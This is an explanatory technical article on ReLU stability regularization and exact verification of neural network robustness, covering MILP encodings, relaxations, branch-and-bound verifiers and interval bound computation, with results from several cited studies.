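# ReLU stability regularization for faster exact verification of neural networks

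## Exact verification and what makes a ReLU neuron unstable

ReLU stability regularization trains neural networks so that a program can later prove facts about them faster. It adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages neurons that may be on for some of the inputs under study and off for others, because these neurons are the main obstacle to a quick proof. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) and tested it on image classifiers.

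The practical motive for verification is the existence of adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person would barely notice but that a network misclassifies. Engineers usually look for them with an attack, a program that searches near an image for an alteration that changes the network's answer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, then pulls it back inside the permitted range. A successful attack shows that a harmful alteration exists, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have worked. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) points out that later attacks have often broken defences that looked sound on publication. Verification aims to prove that no harmful alteration exists.

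### The robustness verification problem

A feed-forward network passes its input x, here the pixel values of an image, through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the outputs h of the layer before by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. The result for each neuron is its pre-activation, z. The neuron then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(z, 0), which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. For layer i, starting from h₀ = x:

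zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ  and  hᵢ = max(zᵢ, 0)

The last layer has no ReLU. Its pre-activations are the output scores, one for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, also fit this description because each convolution is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix.

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Take an image x with correct label y and let every pixel change by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The permitted images form a small box around x, which the literature calls an epsilon-ball (in the maximum norm, written ℓ∞). The network is robust at x if it predicts y for every image in that ball. There are infinitely many such images, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Xiao and colleagues instead state the task as a single minimisation, where f_y is the score of the correct label and f_k the score of a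 rival:

minimise f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) over all x′ in the ball and all wrong labels k

The quantity is the margin by which the correct label's score exceeds its rival's. If the smallest margin is positive, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly. If it is negative, the x′ that attains it is an adversarial example. Only the sign matters for robustness, but the minimisation is still NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. This means that no known algorithm avoids very long running times on the worst cases.

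Verifiers are usually tested on the robustness of image classifiers, but they also check other properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include networks for aircraft collision avoidance and power grid control.

### What an exact verifier can conclude, and what a timeout means

An exact, or complete, verifier is a program that, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. It works with exactly the set of outputs that the network can produce from the ball. A relaxation-based, or incomplete, verifier works with a larger, simpler set that contains all of those outputs and some that no permitted image produces. The larger set is much quicker to search, but the search can only prove that the network is robust, not that it isn't. If the smallest margin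 over the larger set is 0.3, the true smallest margin is at least 0.3, and the network is robust. If it is −0.2, the result is inconclusive, because the true smallest margin could also be −0.2, or it could be 0.5, with all the bad outputs in the part of the set that the relaxation added.

Incomplete verifiers can greatly underestimate a network's robustness. Tjeng and colleagues took small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and computed how far an image must move before the network misclassifies it. The best guarantee from the incomplete verifiers in their comparison was less than half that distance, so these verifiers could fail to verify a network at a radius of 0.05 even if it were robust at 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues had not trained these networks with the verifiers' relaxations in mind, and the bounds are weakest on such networks.

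Exact verifiers are instead limited by their speed, and in practice they run under a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues allowed 1,200 seconds per image, and Xiao and colleagues allowed 120. A verifier that reaches the limit has neither proved the network robust at that input nor found an adversarial example. An exact verifier with a time limit therefore settles only some inputs, as an incomplete verifier does, but a longer limit lets it settle more. A timeout shows only that the program did not finish in time on that hardware, and is not evidence that the network is fragile at that input.

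VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, scores verifiers by the same logic. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Current tools combine these approaches. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. It first runs a PGD attack, which may find a counterexample with little computation, and then computes one round of relaxed bounds. It begins branch and bound only if neither step settles the property. Branch and bound is the exhaustive search that splits the problem into cases and makes the tool exact. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the same competition,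 stops after the first two steps and returns "unknown" for whatever remains. Branch and bound takes most of the time, and faster tools have not removed the difficulty. Kaulen and colleagues report that hard properties often still cannot be settled within a reasonable computing budget.

Exact verification may not be exact for a deployed network, because many verification algorithms assume real-number arithmetic while the network rounds its numbers. A counterexample with a margin near zero can appear or vanish depending on the order of additions. For 2026, the competition's organisers chose one reference implementation to judge counterexamples. Counterexamples that fail in that implementation by at most 0.0001 go into a separate category, where they earn points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

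### Active, inactive, stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU neuron is active on an input if its pre-activation is positive, in which case it passes the value on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Some neurons stay in the same state for every input in an epsilon-ball around an image, while others switch.

If no neuron switched on that ball, the network would be a single linear function there, and finding the smallest margin would be an easy linear program. For each neuron that does switch, the verifier may have to consider an "on" case and an "off" case, usually encoded with a 0-1 variable, so each such neuron can double the number of combinations.

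A neuron is stable on a ball if it keeps one state throughout, and unstable if it does not. That is a fact about the network, and computing it directly would mean examining every pre-activation the ball can produce. A verifier works instead with a lower bound l and an upper bound u that are guaranteed to enclose the pre-activation:

- if l ≥ 0, the neuron is stably active, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with the identity;
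- if u ≤ 0, it is stably inactive, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with zero;
- if l < 0 < u, the verifier treats it as unstable.

"Stable" can therefore mean either that a neuron's true pre-activation range does not cross zero or that the available bounds prove this. If the bounds lie on one side of zero, the true range does too, because the bounds enclose it. But loose bounds can cross zero when the true range does not, so a stable neuron can appear unstable. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a network with four hidden neurons. A quick calculation placed one neuron's pre-activation between −0.16 and 0.9, so the neuron appeared unstable. A slower calculation, using linear programming, raised the lower bound to 0.0 and showed that the neuron was stably active. Counts of unstable neurons based on bounds can thus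 overstate the true number but never understate it, and overstatement leads the verifier to make needless case splits.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the perturbation radius ε. For example, a first-layer neuron with pre-activation z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1 has z = 0.3 at the input (0.6, 0.4). Raising x₁ by ε and lowering x₂ by ε adds 2ε to z, and the opposite changes subtract 2ε. At ε = 0.1, z ranges over [0.1, 0.5], so the neuron is stably active. At ε = 0.2, the range is [−0.1, 0.7], and the neuron is unstable because some inputs in the ball, such as (0.4, 0.6), switch it off. The neuron becomes unstable once ε exceeds 0.15. Both ranges are exact because x₁ and x₂ vary independently. The inputs to neurons in deeper layers generally do not, so simple bounds become loose there.

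Whether a neuron is stable depends on the input as well as the radius. With ε kept at 0.1, the same neuron is unstable around (0.5, 0.5), where z ranges over [−0.1, 0.3], and stably inactive around (0.2, 0.6), where z ranges over [−0.5, −0.1]. A statement that a network "has 100 unstable neurons" can therefore only be an average over test inputs at a stated radius. The number of unstable neurons can also change abruptly with the radius. Tjeng and colleagues examined a network trained for robustness at 0.1 and found that the number of neurons they could not prove stable jumped once the radius passed 0.102. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) raises this sensitivity as an objection to stability penalties that depend on bounds, because changing the radius shifts the bounds and can change the verification speed.

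A neuron that is unstable over a whole ball can still be stable on part of it. At ε = 0.2, the example neuron is unstable over the ball around (0.6, 0.4), but its pre-activation is at least 0.1 on the half where x₁ is at least 0.6. Duong and colleagues built their verifier, VeriStable, around this effect. Each time its search fixes the state of one neuron, VeriStable checks whether others have become stable and skips the cases that this rules out.

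### Clean, PGD and provable accuracy

Papers in this literature use four accuracy measures, each a share of a set of test inputs. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs the network classifies correctly. PGD accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a PGD attack. True robust accuracy is the share on which the network is robust to every permitted perturbation. Provable accuracy is the share on which the verifier proves the network robust within its time limit.

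True robust accuracy lies between provable accuracy and PGD accuracy. It is at least as high as provable accuracy because every input the verifier proves robust is robust, and no higher than PGD accuracy because any input for which PGD finds an adversarial example is not robust. Timeouts lower provable accuracy, and adversarial examples that PGD misses inflate PGD accuracy.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the true figure for four MNIST networks of one design, each trained for a different radius. Their exact verifier finished on every test image, so for these networks provable accuracy and true robust accuracy coincide. The last column gives the share that an earlier, relaxation-based method could prove. (The table restates their error rates as accuracies.)

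| Radius ε | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | True robust accuracy | Proved by relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest radius, the attack and the relaxation bound the true robustness to within two percentage points, so an exact verifier adds little. At a radius of 0.4, the attack overstates robustness by almost ten points, and the relaxation understates it by more than thirteen, even though training minimised that relaxation's bound.

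These networks were unusually easy to verify. Xiao and colleagues also tried an MNIST network with ordinary adversarial training, that is, training on images perturbed by an attack. Its PGD accuracy at radius 0.1 was 95.04%. They ran the exact verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of one hour per image. It proved robustness for 19, disproved it for 4 and ran out of time on the other 77, so the true robust accuracy on those 100 images could be anywhere from 19% to 96%.

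### Co-design

Xiao and colleagues attribute part of this trouble to engineers training a network without considering verification, then handing it to a verifier. They propose co-design, which means training the network from the start so that the later proof is easier. Tjeng and colleagues had already suggested, at the end of their paper, a training penalty that would increase the number of stable neurons. The same complaint has since come up in engineering optimisation, where a trained network stands in for a complicated function inside a larger problem. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, calls the separation of training from the later optimisation an important and largely unexplored source of inefficiency.

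Liu and colleagues want a "verification-friendly" network to be about as accurate as a conventionally trained one, more resistant to attacks, and faster to verify. A network can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a network that labels every image "7" is trivial to verify but useless. Adversarial training, they judge, typically improves robustness without making the network easier to verify.

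A network can classify well even if its neurons rarely switch between active and inactive near any given input, because stability is a local property. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a robust network must respond consistently to small changes in one image and still respond differently to different images. A single neuron can do both. At radius 0.1, the example neuron is stably active around (0.6, 0.4) and stably inactive around (0.2, 0.6), so its output still separates the two inputs, and a verifier doesn't need to split cases for this neuron around either one.

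## Why unstable neurons make exact verification slow

An unstable neuron slows an exact verifier by adding an on-or-off choice to the search, which can double the number of cases, and by loosening the quick bounds that would otherwise settle many cases at once. Both effects appear in how a verifier encodes a ReLU for an optimisation solver.

### The big-M encoding

Take one neuron with pre-activation z and output y = max(z, 0), and suppose that z stays between l and u for every input in the ball, with l < 0 < u. Tjeng and colleagues describe the neuron with four linear constraints and a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1:

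- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the fourth constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which gives y = 0 and requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. At z = 0 either value of a works. In each case, the other of these two constraints excludes nothing, because z already lies between l and u. The name "big-M" comes from M, the traditional symbol for a constant large enough that a constraint has no effect for one value of the binary variable. Here those constants are −l and u.

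A verifier can write every layer this way and add the limits on each pixel. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its optimal value is the exact smallest margin.

A stable neuron needs no binary variable, because a single equation, either y = z or y = 0, replaces all four constraints. The number of binary variables therefore equals the number of neurons that the bounds fail to prove stable.

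### The triangle relaxation

A MILP solver starts with an easier problem, in which a may take any value from 0 to 1. This is an ordinary linear program, which a solver can finish in polynomial time, but it permits outputs that the neuron cannot produce. To see which ones, fix z and vary a. The limit u·a rises as a grows, while the limit z − l(1 − a) falls. The largest y that satisfies both lies where they meet:

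u·a = z − l(1 − a), so a = (z − l)/(u − l) and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This upper limit is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) proves in the same way that relaxing a is equivalent to using the triangle. The side along the horizontal axis has length |l| and the triangle has height u, so its area is u·|l|/2.

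The relaxation's error is largest at z = 0, where it equals u·|l|/(u + |l|). For l = −1 and u = 3, the relaxation has an area of 1.5. At z = 0, it allows outputs up to 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, although the true output is 0.

The error depends on where the range sits as well as on its width. A neuron with range [−2, 2] has an area of 2 and an error of up to 1. One with range [−0.1, 3.9], which is just as wide, has an area of 0.195 and an error of less than 0.1. Both are unstable and both need a binary variable in an exact encoding, but relaxing the neuron that barely crosses zero costs very little. (The product of the two bounds also appears in RS Loss, the penalty of Xiao and colleagues.)

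The constants also affect how tight the relaxation is. Some encodings replace both |l| and u with a single M, the larger of the two. The encoding is still exact when a is binary, but when a is relaxed, the constraints for l = −1 and u = 3 allow an output of 1.5 at z = 0, twice the triangle relaxation's maximum of 0.75.

Errors in one layer create further errors in the next. For example, if two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, then neurons with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ are both unstable, because each pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2]. Their outputs y₁ and y₂ never add up to more than 2, because the sum is 2x₁ if both neurons are on and z₁ or z₂ if only one is. The relaxation allows y₁ up to z₁/2 + 1 and y₂ up to z₂/2 + 1, so it allows a sum of up to x₁ + 2, which can be as high as 3.

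Suppose a neuron in the next layer has pre-activation 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. Its true range is [0.5, 2.5], so it is stably active. But its relaxed range is [−0.5, 2.5], so the verifier treats it as unstable and gives it an unnecessary binary variable. If the verifier relaxes that variable too, the neuron's triangle adds to the error passed to the following layer. In a network with hundreds of neurons per layer, each layer scales these errors by its weights and adds them up. Liao and colleagues found that computing the second layer's bounds more accurately made the third layer's bounds much tighter in an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons.

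### Branch and bound on a small network

The same two neurons can illustrate the search. Suppose 2.5 − y₁ − y₂ is now the network's output margin instead of a hidden pre-activation. The true smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. The verifier has to prove that the margin stays positive.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither neuron fixed | −0.5 | Splits on neuron 1 |
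| Neuron 1 off | 0.5 | Closes the case |
| Neuron 1 on | −0.5 | Splits on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 on | 0.5 | Closes the case |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 0.5 | Closes the case |

A MILP solver obtains each bound from a linear program. Before any variable is fixed, the relaxed minimum is −0.5, for instance at the input (1, 0), where a₁ and a₂ both equal 0.75. The original problem requires both variables to be 0 or 1, so the solver splits into the cases a₁ = 0 and a₁ = 1. With a₁ = 0, y₁ is zero and y₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. With a₁ = 1, the relaxed minimum moves to the input (1, 1) but is still −0.5, because the relaxation permits y₂ = 1 there although z₂ = 0. The real network has a margin of 0.5 at that input, so the solver has not found a counterexample. It then splits on a₂, and both new cases have positive bounds. The proof took five linear programs,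 and the solver did not need to split on a₂ when a₁ = 0.

A bound-propagation verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN can build the same tree without a general-purpose solver. It replaces each unstable ReLU with straight lines above and below it, then substitutes backwards until the bound on the margin is a linear function of the inputs. In the example, y₁ and y₂ both lower the margin, so the verifier uses their upper lines:

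margin ≥ 2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5

The verifier can compute the smallest value of a linear function on a box directly from the function's coefficients. After the split, it substitutes y₁ = 0 in one case and y₁ = z₁ in the other and repeats the calculation. The first case gives 1.5 − x₁/2 + x₂/2, which is at least 0.5. The second gives 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can be as low as −0.5. These bounds require little more than matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can compute them for many cases at once. On larger networks they are usually looser than the solver's bounds, and the verifier compensates by processing more cases.

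Looser bounds inside the network lead to a deeper search. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing verifiers of this kind compute the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and afterwards improve only the output bound, because recomputing them all is too slow. In a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable, recomputing could take 10 seconds for a single case. Their method uses the constraint that each split adds, such as z₁ ≥ 0, to shrink the box of inputs, then refreshes the hidden bounds in 0.3 seconds. On some benchmarks it reduced the number of cases by as much as 96%.

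### The worst case and what happens in practice

If U neurons are unstable, each can be on or off, so there are 2^U combinations. Fixing one combination leaves a single linear program, so an exact verifier has to check at most 2^U fully fixed cases. This bound is about a million for 20 unstable neurons and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100. Making one neuron stable halves the bound, and making ten stable divides it by 1,024, which is why stability regularization aims to reduce the number of unstable neurons.

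In practice, verifiers visit far fewer than 2^U cases. When a verifier closes a case after fixing d neurons, it settles all 2^(U−d) combinations below it. Some combinations do not occur for any input in the ball, and the verifier can discard these as soon as it detects the contradiction. Choosing well which neuron to split next lets it close cases earlier. Verifiers can also reuse earlier results. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes BICCOS, which turns settled cases into extra constraints that narrow the rest of the search.

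The growth can still be exponential in practice. Liao and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons at a radius of 0.026. It proved robustness for 33% of images with a limit of 10 seconds per image, and for 40% with a limit of 2,000 seconds. Attacks had found counterexamples for about a tenth of the images, so about half the images remained undecided even at the longer limit. Liao and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the number of cases growing exponentially with the number of neurons the verifier must split, while the number it can process grows only in proportion to the time allowed.

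### Adding instability without changing the function

Comparing trained networks doesn't easily show whether instability itself slows verification, because networks with fewer unstable neurons usually differ in other ways too. In *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, Li and Nguyen (2025) allow a more controlled comparison with ReluSplitter, a tool that adds unstable neurons to a network without changing its outputs. They built it to make harder test problems whose correct answers are already known.

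By default, ReluSplitter looks for stably active neurons. In one example, a neuron's pre-activation z ranges over [3, 7]. The tool picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two others, which compute max(z − 4.5, 0) and max(4.5 − z, 0). A neuron in an added layer subtracts the second output from the first, adds 4.5 and applies a ReLU. Because max(t, 0) − max(−t, 0) = t for every number t, this recovers z exactly.

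The pre-activations of the two replacements range over [−1.5, 2.5] and [−2.5, 1.5], so both are unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 on-off combinations instead of 4. At most 12 of these can occur, because the two new neurons are never on together, but the verifier has to rule out the others. The relaxation is also looser. At z = 4.5, each new neuron's relaxed output can be up to 0.94 too high, so the recovered value can lie anywhere between about 3.56 and 5.44.

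The change also makes the network larger, which could slow verification by itself. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network, with the same added neurons but set so that stable neurons stay stable. They started from problems that each verifier could solve within one or two minutes, and gave the modified versions three times as long. They ran every version five times and took the median time. The table gives the verification time of the modified networks as a multiple of the original time. Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum are exact verifiers, like alpha-beta-CROWN.

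| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected | alpha-beta-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
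| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21 (CIFAR-10, convolutional) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet (CIFAR-10, residual) | alpha-beta-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

The MNIST and Oval21 results support the causal claim most clearly, because the control networks took about as long as the originals while the destabilised ones took several times longer on average. The medians are much lower than the means, which Li and Nguyen attribute to the many trivial problems in their set, where loading libraries and reading files takes most of the time. On harder problems the slowdown was often severe, and the measured times understate it because runs stopped at the time limit. Li and Nguyen reran 55 destabilised problems that had timed out in the two CIFAR-10 benchmarks, and only 7 finished within a new limit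 of 20 minutes.

Two rows are weaker evidence. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not slow down on ACAS Xu, probably because it splits input ranges instead of neuron states when a network has few inputs, and these networks have five. On SRI ResNet, the control networks were already four times slower on average, so size accounts for much of the slowdown.

Each neuron added in the experiment both creates a choice and loosens the relaxation, so the results do not separate the two effects. The experiment also adds these neurons in artificial, perfectly opposed pairs. The results therefore show that instability can make the same function much slower to verify, but they do not measure how much time a training penalty would save by removing an ordinary unstable neuron.

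### Predicting which problems are hard

A network's size is a poor predictor of how long verification will take. Liao and colleagues compare their 500-neuron MNIST network, on which half the images remained undecided, with a CIFAR-10 residual network of 107,496 neurons. Alpha-beta-CROWN left no image undecided on the larger network and took 2 seconds per image. The larger network's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, and it classified only 29% of images correctly. Tjeng and colleagues had reported a similar pattern with their MILP verifier: solving time correlated more closely with the number of neurons they could not prove stable than with the total number of neurons. The networks in these comparisons also differ in their weights and accuracy, so the results are consistent with unstable neurons slowing verification but do not prove it.

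For individual images, the number of unstable neurons is a weak predictor of verification time. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a classifier to recognise runs that would time out, so that they could stop them early. They tested it with three verifiers on up to eleven benchmarks. Every 10 seconds, the classifier predicted whether the run would finish within 600 seconds. It used information about the problem, including the number of unstable neurons and the margin left by an attack, and about the search, such as the number of open cases and the current lower bound. On average, it identified 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have finished. Stopping runs early reduced total computing time by 64% with little loss in the number of problems solved.

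Kaulen and colleagues then measured how much each fact contributed to the predictions. The state of the search tree contributed most. The number of unstable neurons contributed little for alpha-beta-CROWN and VeriNet, two of the three verifiers. They suggest this is because the number limits how deep the tree can become, and 600 seconds is too short for the search to come near that limit.

This finding has limited bearing on stability training. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each benchmark, and each benchmark used a single network. The classifiers could therefore learn only what makes some images harder to verify than others on the same network, after 10 seconds of searching had removed the easy ones. Stability training changes the network itself to reduce the number of unstable neurons across all images, and the study did not compare networks with different numbers of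 unstable neurons.

### Limits of the count

Some verification problems are slow to solve even with few binary variables. Liao and colleagues took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 16,634 neurons and encoded only 45 to 60 of them exactly, relaxing the rest. On one test image, the commercial solver Gurobi needed 252 seconds with 45 binary variables and 306 seconds with 60. Even then, the bound was not tight enough to prove the image robust. Solving time also depended on the order of splitting. With the same 60 neurons, one fixed order took 281 seconds and another took 971.

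Unstable neurons also differ greatly in how much they affect the result, which a simple count ignores. To choose which neurons to encode exactly, Liao and colleagues solve the fully relaxed problem, check how far each neuron's relaxed output is from the true ReLU value in that solution, and estimate how much of this error reaches the quantity they are bounding. If none of a neuron's error reaches that quantity, encoding the neuron exactly cannot improve the bound. With 4 binary variables chosen this way, the bounds were as tight as with 24 chosen by an older rule that considers only the weight and the width of the neuron's range. Their verifier runs alpha-beta-CROWN briefly and then solves many small MILPs of this kind. On six hard networks it left 8–15% of images undecided, compared with 20–58% for alpha-beta-CROWN with a 2,000-second limit.

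The number of unstable neurons at the start of a search is also higher than the number the verifier will have to split, because some become stable partway through. VeriStable, which Duong and colleagues built to use this effect, looks for such neurons by tightening their bounds with an optimisation solver. This takes time, so it tries only a limited number, starting with those that have a bound close to zero. In the four-neuron network described earlier, proving one neuron stable raised the lower bound on the margin from −0.166 to −0.094. The verifier then split another neuron, and the "off" case closed immediately with a bound of 0.0001.

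Duong and colleagues tested VeriStable on 51 MNIST problems chosen for their difficulty, with a limit of 900 seconds each. NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends, solved 4. Adding detection of newly stable neurons raised this to 6. Processing many cases in parallel without that detection solved 14, and using both solved 38. Restarting unproductive searches brought the total to 48. Detecting newly stable neurons therefore helped much more when combined with parallel processing. It was most effective early in the search, when each neuron that becomes stable removes the most cases.

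*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some unstable neurons do not need the usual binary variable, depending on the direction of the optimisation. Suppose the verifier is minimising a margin, and a neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to it with a positive weight. Minimising the margin then pushes the neuron's output y down to the larger of its two lower bounds, 0 and z, which is exactly the ReLU's value, max(z, 0). The triangle's error lies entirely above the ReLU, so it has no effect, and a linear program gives the exact answer. If the weight is negative, the minimisation pushes y up into the triangle, and the neuron still needs its binary variable. The signs are reversed when the verifier computes an upper bound. Xu and colleagues derive this by writing the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2 and determining which absolute values a linear program can handle exactly.

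The saving applies only to the last hidden layer. The 50% reduction described in the paper is for the variables needed to compute a lower bound and an upper bound together. A robustness proof needs only the lower bound on the margin, and the saving for that bound depends on the weights. In the two-neuron example, where the margin is 2.5 − y₁ − y₂, both weights are negative and the method saves nothing. If the margin were y₁ + y₂ plus a constant, the lower bound would need no binary variables.

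For earlier layers, Xu and colleagues argue that each unstable neuron still requires its own binary variable, assuming that P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved quickly). This can be true only as a worst-case claim. For example, if every weight after the first hidden layer were non-negative, the margin would be a convex function of the input, and a linear program could minimise it exactly with no binary variables in any layer.

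Their measured gains are moderate. They compared the new encoding with a standard one on ten small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images per network and a 2,000-second limit. The new encoding avoided one to six timeouts per network. Average time fell by 10.0–34.4% among the images that each encoding solved, and by 1.8–23.5% with timeouts included. On seven difficult problems with a much longer limit, the new encoding was 1.3 to 2.6 times faster. Both encodings use the single constant M described above, so the gain over an encoding with separate, tighter constants could differ.

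Xu and colleagues also built a complete verifier, LayerABS, which treats each hidden layer as a temporary last layer so that the saving applies there too. It starts with quick relaxed bounds, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and encodes the whole network only if that fails. Most of its advantage over MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, comes from these stages. On an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, MIPVerify timed out on 34 of 100 images and averaged 925 seconds. LayerABS with the standard encoding timed out on 17 and averaged 465 seconds, and the new encoding reduced the average only to 440.

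## Estimating neuron bounds during training

A stability penalty needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation, for each training image. Every update changes the weights and therefore the bounds, so the bounds have to be recomputed at each training step. Training also needs the derivatives of the bounds with respect to the weights, which the optimiser uses to push a bound past zero. A verifier works on a finished network and needs no derivatives, so it can spend far longer on each bound.

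### The cost of the verifier's bounds

MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, can bound a neuron's pre-activation in three ways. Interval arithmetic uses only the bounds of the previous layer. Linear programming minimises and maximises the pre-activation over the relaxation of all earlier layers, which takes two linear programs per neuron. A full MILP keeps the binary variables and finds the exact range, but its running time can grow exponentially.

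MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and moves to a slower method only if the neuron's state is still unknown. If interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.2, the neuron is active, and a tighter bound would not change its encoding. On one MNIST network, this order reduced the time for computing bounds from 7.66 to 3.44 seconds per image. MIPVerify uses only interval arithmetic in the first layer, where it is exact because the pixels vary independently.

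Linear-programming bounds take far too long to compute during training. Xiao and colleagues ran MIPVerify with these bounds on the MNIST network they had trained with a stability penalty for radius 0.1. Computing the bounds and building the MILP took 4.98 seconds per image, while solving it took only 0.49 seconds. Training had made 70 passes over the 60,000 MNIST training images, so computing the bounds at five seconds per image would have taken about eight months.

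Computing derivatives is a smaller obstacle. Tsay shows that if a linear program's optimum is unique and non-degenerate, the derivative of its optimal value follows from the dual variables, which solvers return with the solution. Tsay uses this to penalise a loose relaxation of the network's output, and finds that solving the linear programs for one training point per batch can be enough. Bounding the hidden neurons this way would take much more computation. The MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues has 1,668 neurons after the first layer, so it could need 3,336 linear programs for each image, two per neuron.

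### Naive interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each of these linear programs with a sum. Split the weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. A pre-activation is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its maximum and every input with a negative weight is at its minimum. For layer i:

uᵢ = Wᵢ⁺ max(uᵢ₋₁, 0) + Wᵢ⁻ max(lᵢ₋₁, 0) + bᵢ

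lᵢ = Wᵢ⁺ max(lᵢ₋₁, 0) + Wᵢ⁻ max(uᵢ₋₁, 0) + bᵢ

Taking the maximum of each of the previous layer's pre-activation bounds and zero gives bounds on that layer's outputs. The first layer uses the pixel limits x − ε and x + ε instead. For example, suppose a neuron's pre-activation is 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 1, where h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [1, 2]. Its upper bound is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and its lower bound is 0 − 6 + 1 = −5. The neuron is stably inactive because its upper bound is not positive.

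Like the network, these formulas use only multiplication, addition and the maximum with zero, so standard training software can differentiate them automatically. Evaluating them takes roughly as much computation as another pass or two through the network. Certified training relies on the same bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), though it uses them to bound the network's output.

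Interval bounds become looser with depth. The same bounds can be calculated by tracking each interval's centre and radius. The new centre is W times the old centre plus b, and the new radius is |W| times the old radius, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Because no entry of |W| is negative, uncertainty from different inputs always adds up, even where it would cancel in the real network. Tsay notes that the widths compound from layer to layer.

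### Cancelling terms through active neurons

Xiao and colleagues recover some of the lost cancellation with improved interval arithmetic. An active neuron outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so the calculation can substitute the pre-activation's formula instead of using only its range.

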